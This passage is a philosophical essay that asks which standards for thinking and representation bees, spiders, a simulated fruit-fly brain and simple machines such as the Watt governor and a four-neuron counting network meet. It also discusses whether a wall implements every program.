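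This may require less planning than it seems. A spider could follow a few rules, such as "look along the beam, go back to the prey if the beam ends, and walk to the last support you looked at", without imagining itself on both routes and comparing the results. But following these rules is also a search, and a chess engine likewise finds a good move by following lines of play and abandoning the bad ones. The spider searches before it moves, and the result guides it after the prey has gone out of sight.

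The spider also has to recognise the correct support from the ground after seeing it from above, even though the image on its retina has changed completely. This is good evidence of a constancy, and probably better evidence than the bumblebee's retina provides. If conscious vision evolved to help animals plan over a distance, the same behaviour would suggest that the spider is conscious, because it must keep what it remembers separate from what it now sees. That theory of consciousness is contested, but the evidence that the spider stores information does not depend on it.

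### Which standards the animals meet

The verdicts depend on the animal and the activity.

| Standard | Wasps, in the nesting experiments | Bees | Jumping spiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual constancy | Not shown | Probably met | Probably met |
| Acts on information about absent things | Met | Met | Met |
| Concepts that recombine freely | No evidence | Not shown | No evidence |
| Concepts that recombine to some extent | No evidence | Probably met | Disputed |
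| Inference | No good evidence | Disputed | Disputed |
| Compares or searches through options before acting | Not shown | Partly met | Probably met |
| Monitors its own uncertainty | No evidence | Disputed | No evidence |

Whether bees make inferences depends on which account of inference is right. They easily meet Buckner's, because they treat new images as similar to ones they know. There is no evidence that they take one thought to support another, as Boghossian requires. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is the hardest to apply. Carruthers argues that a foraging bee can also use information such as "nectar is 200 m from the hive, 30° west of the sun" to fly home, by adding 180° to the direction. This rule depends on the structure of the information, but that structure may be more like an arrow on a map than the parts of a sentence.

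Carruthers also argues that such behaviour can't be associative, because a bee may show it after a single experience and without any history of reward. But learning from a single experience doesn't rule out association, since one bad meal can create a lasting association and bees can learn an odour from one trial. It matters more that the bee flies a route she has never flown before.

Better evidence comes from bees whose food source has run out. According to Carruthers, Thomas Seeley found that most of them wait in the hive the next morning and ignore dances for other places. When a dance shows nectar at their old site, they go back to it. The dance seems to change their view of whether the site has food, without the gradual retraining that extinction or counterconditioning would need. The dance might only trigger an old habit, but that habit would have to be tied to one particular direction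 and distance.

Bees also weigh several factors when they choose a new home. Scouts consider a cavity's size, entrance, height, dampness and distance, and sometimes inspect a site that another scout has advertised before they continue their own dance. Some results suggest that insects understand what an action achieves. In a 2017 experiment described in American Scientist, bumblebees watched others roll a ball to a target for sugar. When their turn came, they often used a closer ball than the demonstrator had, even if it was a different colour. They had never rolled a ball before, so they could not have learned this by trial and error.

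Bees therefore have a much stronger claim than the self-editing thermostat program to making decisions based on an aim and information about how to achieve it. They do not meet Davidson's standard, which requires them to interpret the speech of others. Bees communicate by dancing, but nobody has shown that they understand that a dance can be false. If bees do combine goals and spatial memories to work out new routes, this is a reason to think that Davidson's standard is too strict.

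### A fly's brain in software

A simulated insect brain would let researchers compare an animal with software that copies it. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues built such a simulation from the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Incoming signals raise or lower each simulated neuron's voltage, which slowly returns to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends signals of its own. The size of each voltage change depends on the number of connections between the two neurons, and its direction depends on the chemical that the sending neuron uses.

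When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They used the model to predict which other neurons would trigger feeding, and tested the predictions by using light to activate the same neurons in living flies. The wiring alone therefore explains a surprising amount of what the brain does.

A hungry fly and a full one can have the same wiring but different chemicals spreading through their brains. The 2024 model left out these chemicals, learning, and any activity that neurons have without input, and it had no body. A conclusion about the fly applies to the model only if the model includes whatever the conclusion was based on. If a fly wants food partly because of its hunger chemicals, this model leaves out an important part of wanting food.

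A more complete copy with a simulated body would get different verdicts from different standards.

- **Behaviour and the intentional stance.** If the copy acted like a fly in all circumstances, it would have beliefs and desires exactly to the extent that the fly does.
- **Perceptual constancy.** The copy would recover the same properties from changing input. If the fly perceives, the copy could fail to perceive only because its world was simulated or because its states lacked a biological function.
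- **Structured beliefs and desires.** The copy would have the same organisation as the fly, so it would pass or fail Carruthers's test together with it.
- **Learning.** A copy with fixed connections would be in the same position as a trained network that engineers have frozen. Butlin could count it as an agent if the fly's own learning was of the right kind, whereas Kenton and colleagues would ask whether it still adapts.

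The condition about function is less of an obstacle for a fly simulation than for most software. Researchers copied the simulation's circuits from a fly, which had them because they helped its ancestors survive, whereas Swampman's brain matched a person's only by chance. A supporter of teleosemantics could say that the copied circuits keep their functions, as a copied gene does. Another could reply that the copy feeds no animal and leaves no offspring, so its circuits now serve the researchers' purposes instead of the fly's. Teleosemantics can't settle the case without a rule about whether copies keep their functions.

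Searle would reject the copy however detailed it was. In 1980 he considered a program that simulates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation would reproduce the order of the signals but not the brain's causal powers. His argument is hard to test on a fly, since nobody claims that a fly understands anything as complicated as a story. If the copy could learn where food was, remember the place and work out a new route to it, Searle would have to say which causal power it still lacked.

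## Whether letting in simple machines refutes a standard

A copied fly brain is complicated enough for people to disagree about it, so critics of a standard usually choose a much simpler example and argue in three steps.

1. The standard counts some device as thinking or perceiving.
2. The device plainly does neither.
3. So the standard is wrong.

Searle argued this way from McCarthy's thermostat, and Block from his own lookup machine. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Someone more confident in the standard than in the premise that the device doesn't think can keep the standard and conclude that the device does think.

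### How secure the premises are

Critics sometimes get premise 1 wrong. In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga (2016) answers the objection that theories based on function would make tree rings represent a tree's age. In the version of teleosemantics he defends, a representation needs a sender that evolved to produce it when some condition holds and a receiver that evolved to respond to it. Tree rings don't qualify, because nothing in a tree evolved to respond to them.

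Saliva is a harder case. The salivary glands produce it when food arrives, and it prepares the digestive system, so it seems to qualify as a message that means "food". Schulte gives the similar example of vasopressin, a hormone that the brain releases when the blood is too concentrated and that makes the kidneys retain water.

Premise 2 usually rests on intuition. Searle does argue that people talk as if machines had minds because we make tools to serve our own purposes. We naturally say, for example, that an automatic door "knows" when to open. If he is right, this way of talking is not evidence that the door knows anything, but his explanation doesn't show that the door knows nothing.

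A philosophy blog post, *2. The Evidence*, challenges premise 2 for animals. It argues that if a scientific description of a human capacity also fits fruit flies, we need a reason to call the fly's capacity less real than ours. The mathematician Vito Volterra's model of predators and prey was first applied to fish, and nobody thinks it describes other species only metaphorically. The challenge is fair for flies but much weaker for thermostats, because so little of what we say about human beliefs fits them.

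The strength of premise 2 also depends on the word in dispute. Almost everyone agrees that a thermostat doesn't think. But "represent" is partly a technical term, and most people have no firm opinion about whether a thermostat represents the temperature. The argument is therefore much stronger against a standard for thinking than against a theory of representation.

### From two wires to four neurons

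In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of toy vehicles. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the same side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If there is a lamp on the left, the left wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swerves right and slows down in the dark. It looks afraid of the lamp. If someone crosses the wires, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it, which looks like aggression.

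A standard based on what observers would naturally say must credit the vehicle with an emotion, and swapping two plugs would change which emotion it is. Braitenberg thought that people who see only behaviour tend to imagine a more complicated mechanism than the real one. Premise 2 is very secure in this case because the vehicle only turns and changes speed, while a mouse that is afraid of a place may avoid it the next day or stay hidden even when hungry.

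The governor that James Watt used on steam engines is a more useful machine. Two heavy balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. In a simple version with arms of length L hinged at the central axis, the angle θ between each arm and the vertical at a steady speed satisfies

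cos θ = g / (ω²L),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute and 60° at 60 turns.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the angle of the governor's arms doesn't represent the engine's speed, because the two continuously affect each other and equations describing this explain everything the governor does. He added that the angle matches the speed only when the engine runs steadily. William Bechtel replied that the valve can respond to the speed only through the angle, so the angle stands in for the speed.

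The mismatch during a change of speed is weak evidence for van Gelder, because a representation can be out of date. If the hinges rusted with the arms at 44°, the valve would stay as far open as it should be at 50 turns a minute, whatever the engine's speed. We could say that the arms misrepresent the speed, but saying that the hinges have rusted explains the fault just as well. Bechtel and van Gelder agree about how the governor works but disagree about how much a representation has to explain, so the example of the governor can't settle their dispute.

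*Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (Vasas and Chittka, 2018) describes a device that estimates how many shapes are on a card. Most people would call that intelligent. An influential earlier model used 530 units for a similar task, according to *Counting insects*. The new one needs only four units because it receives the shapes one at a time, as a bee would see them while flying 1 or 2 cm above the card.

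1. The first neuron responds to changes in brightness, such as the edge of a shape.
2. The second receives a strong signal from the first, so any recent change brings it close to its maximum.
3. The third receives a weak signal from the first and keeps most of it for a while, so its activity grows with the number of changes.
4. The fourth subtracts the third neuron's activity from the second's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second neuron is at 1 and that each shape adds 0.06 to the third. The fourth is then at 0.88 after two shapes and 0.76 after four. If the bee leaves whenever the fourth neuron falls below 0.8, it will land on cards with two shapes and reject cards with four. A rule of this kind reproduced the choices of a real bee when Vasas and Chittka gave the network what the bee would have seen along its flight path. The network also ranked an empty card as having fewer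 shapes than any other, which was better than real bees had done, since they had failed to choose an empty card over one with two shapes.

Other researchers had taken the bees' success with empty cards as a sign that bees have a concept of zero. Vasas and Chittka reply that the task requires no concept or "understanding". This is the argument from over-generosity, since four neurons would have a concept of zero if success at the task were enough for one.

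The argument succeeds against this particular test, although a defender of the task could object that the network doesn't do all of it. The bee's flight path supplies the shapes in a convenient order, and Vasas and Chittka had to assume an ideal path for the test with empty cards. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* adds that they tuned the circuit by hand. But adding a flight routine and a way of learning the tuning would hardly give the network a concept of zero.

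The model doesn't show that bees have no number concepts, because bees may solve the task differently. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, found that bumblebees inspect the items one by one, which supports one part of the model. Vasas and Chittka also suggest a test of the rest of the model. The network evaluates each card separately, so a bee that works the same way should be unable to learn to choose the middle one of three numbers.

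The simplicity of its parts is not a good reason to deny that something thinks. A person also counts using neurons that add and subtract signals, and none of those neurons understands numbers. The better reason to deny that the network thinks is that it can use its estimate to stay or leave, but can't store it for later or combine it with another one.

### Fodor's crumpled shirt

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted a principled way to deny that very simple systems have representations. Silvers (1989) explains in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* that critics had objected that Fodor's theory of mind gave no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips. Fodor answered in 1986 with the example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims away from bright light.

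*Semantic properties and the computational model of mind* (Campbell, 1990) sets out Fodor's proposal. Fodor calls a property nomic if a law of nature applies to things because they have it. The intensity of light is nomic, so a sensor can respond to it directly. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic, because crumpled shirts differ in fabric, colour and folds, and no law covers them all. Yet a person can respond to this property, for example by seeing a crumpled shirt and fetching an iron. Fodor thinks the person detects nomic properties, infers from them that the object is a crumpled shirt, and acts on that conclusion. Paramecia and thermostats respond only to nomic properties, so he concludes that they don't have representations.

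Campbell objects that the nonnomic property plays no part in explaining the response. Suppose Fred sees a car crash and calls for help. If the crash had been a film stunt that looked the same, the same light would have reached his eyes and he would have made the same call. Fred called because he took the crash for an accident, not because it was one. But Fodor's test was supposed to determine whether a creature takes things to be a certain way.

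The same problem affects the paramecium. Being the sun is not a nomic property, since another star with the same mass and brightness would have the same effects. Someone could therefore say that paramecia flee from the sun and sometimes mistake a lamp for it. We could reject this description only if we already knew that they don't represent the sun.

Fodor admits he has no strict test for when a creature is responding to a nonnomic property, but he offers three signs. The creature may name the property. Its response may stay the same even when the physical details vary widely. And other creatures may receive the same stimulation but respond differently because they know different things.

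An image classifier shows all three signs to some extent. Suppose a network has learned from labelled photographs to print "crumpled shirt". It names the property, at least in the sense of printing the words. It gives the same answer for silk and cotton, and for folds that weren't in its training pictures. Another network with the same camera but different training would respond differently to the same shirt.

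Campbell suggests a reply on Fodor's behalf. A fairly reliable shirt detector would really be responding to typical features of shirts, and would fail when those features were missing. But people also rely on typical features, and can miss a shirt rolled into a ball. A perfect detector wouldn't help Fodor either, because it would establish a lawful connection between crumpled shirts and its output, so being a crumpled shirt would be a nomic property after all.

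Unlike the classifier, a person can use new information to reinterpret an image. If you tell someone that the shirt is a painting, they won't try to iron it, even though the image hasn't changed. The classifier will keep printing the same label. A vision-language model can use the remark to change its answer. Fodor's emphasis on inference is therefore more useful than his distinction between two kinds of property, but it leaves open what counts as an inference.

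Fodor's verdict on paramecia is also less secure than it was, because there is now some evidence that they can learn to discriminate between stimuli. If they can, trained and untrained paramecia might respond differently to the same stimulus, which is close to his third sign.

### What each reply costs

Someone whose standard includes a simple device can accept the device as a minimal case. Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, goes further, arguing that many simple detectors are full representations. In one species of cricket, a nerve cell called AN2 fires in response to bats' ultrasound, and the cricket steers away. Artiga argues that treating this activity as a representation of a bat helps to explain the behaviour, guides research and allows for mistakes. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, however, counts such detectors as representations only "in the way zero is a number".

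Argentine ants show what a mistake might look like. They recognise dead nestmates by chemical signs and carry them away. When researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers took 90% of them to the refuse pile. The workers seem to have mistaken the pupae for corpses. Burge could reply, as he does about bacteria, that a chemical explanation is complete without mentioning representation.

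Artiga replies that if being a representation consists in having certain functions, an explanation that leaves representation out doesn't compete with one that mentions it. In the same way, explaining a fire by an electrical discharge doesn't rule out explaining it by lightning. This reply makes it permissible to call the ant's state a representation, but doesn't yet make it informative. Schulte presses this point in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, arguing that the real explanatory challenge remains unanswered. Anyone who accepts that the ant and the cricket have representations needs a further standard to say what a bee has that those insects may lack.

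Treating mind as a matter of degree avoids a sharp border, which fits with gradual evolution. But a scale can still have a zero. Searle says that his understanding of German is partial, while a computer's understanding "is zero". A defender of this view also has to say what the scale measures. A thermostat can outscore a mouse on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, for example, and a scale based on the amount of stored information would place a telephone directory above many animals. There may be several scales, with no correct way to combine them.

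A third option is to add a condition. Artiga suggests excluding saliva by requiring that a signal be arbitrary, meaning that something else could have done the same job. A different nerve signal could have made the cricket steer away, whereas the link between saliva and digestion is much tighter. This condition wouldn't exclude the self-editing thermostat program, because its designer could have stored the temperature in any code.

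The philosopher Kim Sterelny proposed the stricter condition that a creature must be able to detect the same distant thing through different cues. Piping plovers meet it because they try to distract predators that approach their nests in various ways. The ants fail it because they rely on a specific chemical cue. Artiga objects that some human representations would fail it too. Five-month-old infants respond differently to pictures with the general shape of a spider, which suggests an innate representation triggered by a few specific features.

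Each of the following conditions excludes an ordinary thermostat and the Watt governor, but has costs elsewhere.

| Added condition | A machine that may still meet it | People or animals it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual constancy | The program that works out the width of a box | Animals that rely mainly on smell |
| Several cues for the same distant thing | A fire alarm that responds to both smoke and heat | Infants, in their innate response to spider shapes |
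| Learning from experience | A heating controller that uses Q-learning | Newborn animals that rely on innate senses |
| Use of language | A chatbot | Bees and human infants |

A condition therefore needs some justification besides excluding a device that seems too simple to qualify. Constancy has one, because it helps psychologists explain illusions. The case for requiring language is much weaker.

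The last option is to say that "think" covers several different things. This fits McCarthy's piecemeal approach, and he refuses in advance to answer critics who say a machine has no mental qualities "unless it also does X". We could then say that the governor registers the engine's speed but doesn't perceive, infer or decide anything. For simple devices this seems the best reply, because we keep the useful part of the description and agree with the critic that the device doesn't think.

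Separating several senses of "think" does mean giving up a single answer to whether something thinks. It also makes a standard too easy to protect, since its defender can dismiss every counterexample as involving some other sense. Searle points out that if computers "understand" only as an automatic door does, the claim that they understand isn't worth discussing. He criticized Allen Newell and Herbert Simon because they claimed that computers had exactly the same kind of cognition as humans. A defender should therefore say which senses apply to people, and what we can expect of a machine that meets each one.

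### Whether a wall runs programs

None of these replies would answer a more radical version of the argument. The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. According to the philosopher Shagrir, Searle made a similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. If these claims are right and a mind is whatever runs the right program, then the wall has a mind. A standard based on programs then couldn't exclude anything, whereas a standard that merely includes thermostats can still exclude stones.

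A simplified version of Putnam's construction shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose the thermostat program reads 18.6, 19.2, 18.9 and 19.3, so the heater goes on, off, on and off. During the same four minutes, the molecules in a wall move, so the wall passes through four different physical states, w1 to w4. If we define "on" as "w1 or w3" and "off" as "w2 or w4", the wall has gone through the same sequence as the heater. With other definitions, the wall would match any other program that passes through four steps.

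Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails because matching one sequence is not enough. To run a program, a system must also be one that would have responded correctly to inputs it didn't receive. If the second reading had been 18.0, the thermostat program would have kept the heater on. Nothing about the wall ensures that it would then have been in w1 or w3. Chalmers accepts that some very simple automata are still too easy to implement, so he also requires a program's states to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

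In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop replies that what a program would have done with other inputs can't matter in this way. Suppose an engineer knows which readings the thermostat program will receive tomorrow and deletes every instruction that those readings won't trigger. The shortened program will do exactly what the full one would have done. Bishop is mainly concerned with conscious experience, and it would be strange if deleting instructions that would never run could remove one.

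Chalmers's requirement is less strange for thinking, because many of our words for thinking describe abilities. A child who answers "12" to 7 + 5 knows how to add only if they would have answered "13" to 7 + 6. There is therefore good reason to apply the requirement to thinking, whether or not it is right about consciousness. The requirement makes premise 1 false for the wall.

Shagrir raises a problem that remains even if walls don't run programs. One system may implement several different automata at once. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each between 0 and 10 volts. The output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 if both inputs are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. If we count only voltages above 5 as "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". If we count everything above 2.5 as "true", the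 output is true when at least one input is true, so the same gate computes "or".

Both descriptions hold for every possible input, so Chalmers's requirement about other inputs doesn't help us choose between them, but what the gate is connected to might. If its output goes to a lamp that lights only above 5 volts, there is good reason to say it computes "and". A standard for thinking that mentions only the program a system runs may therefore be incomplete, because which program it runs can depend on how the rest of the system, or the outside world, uses the result.
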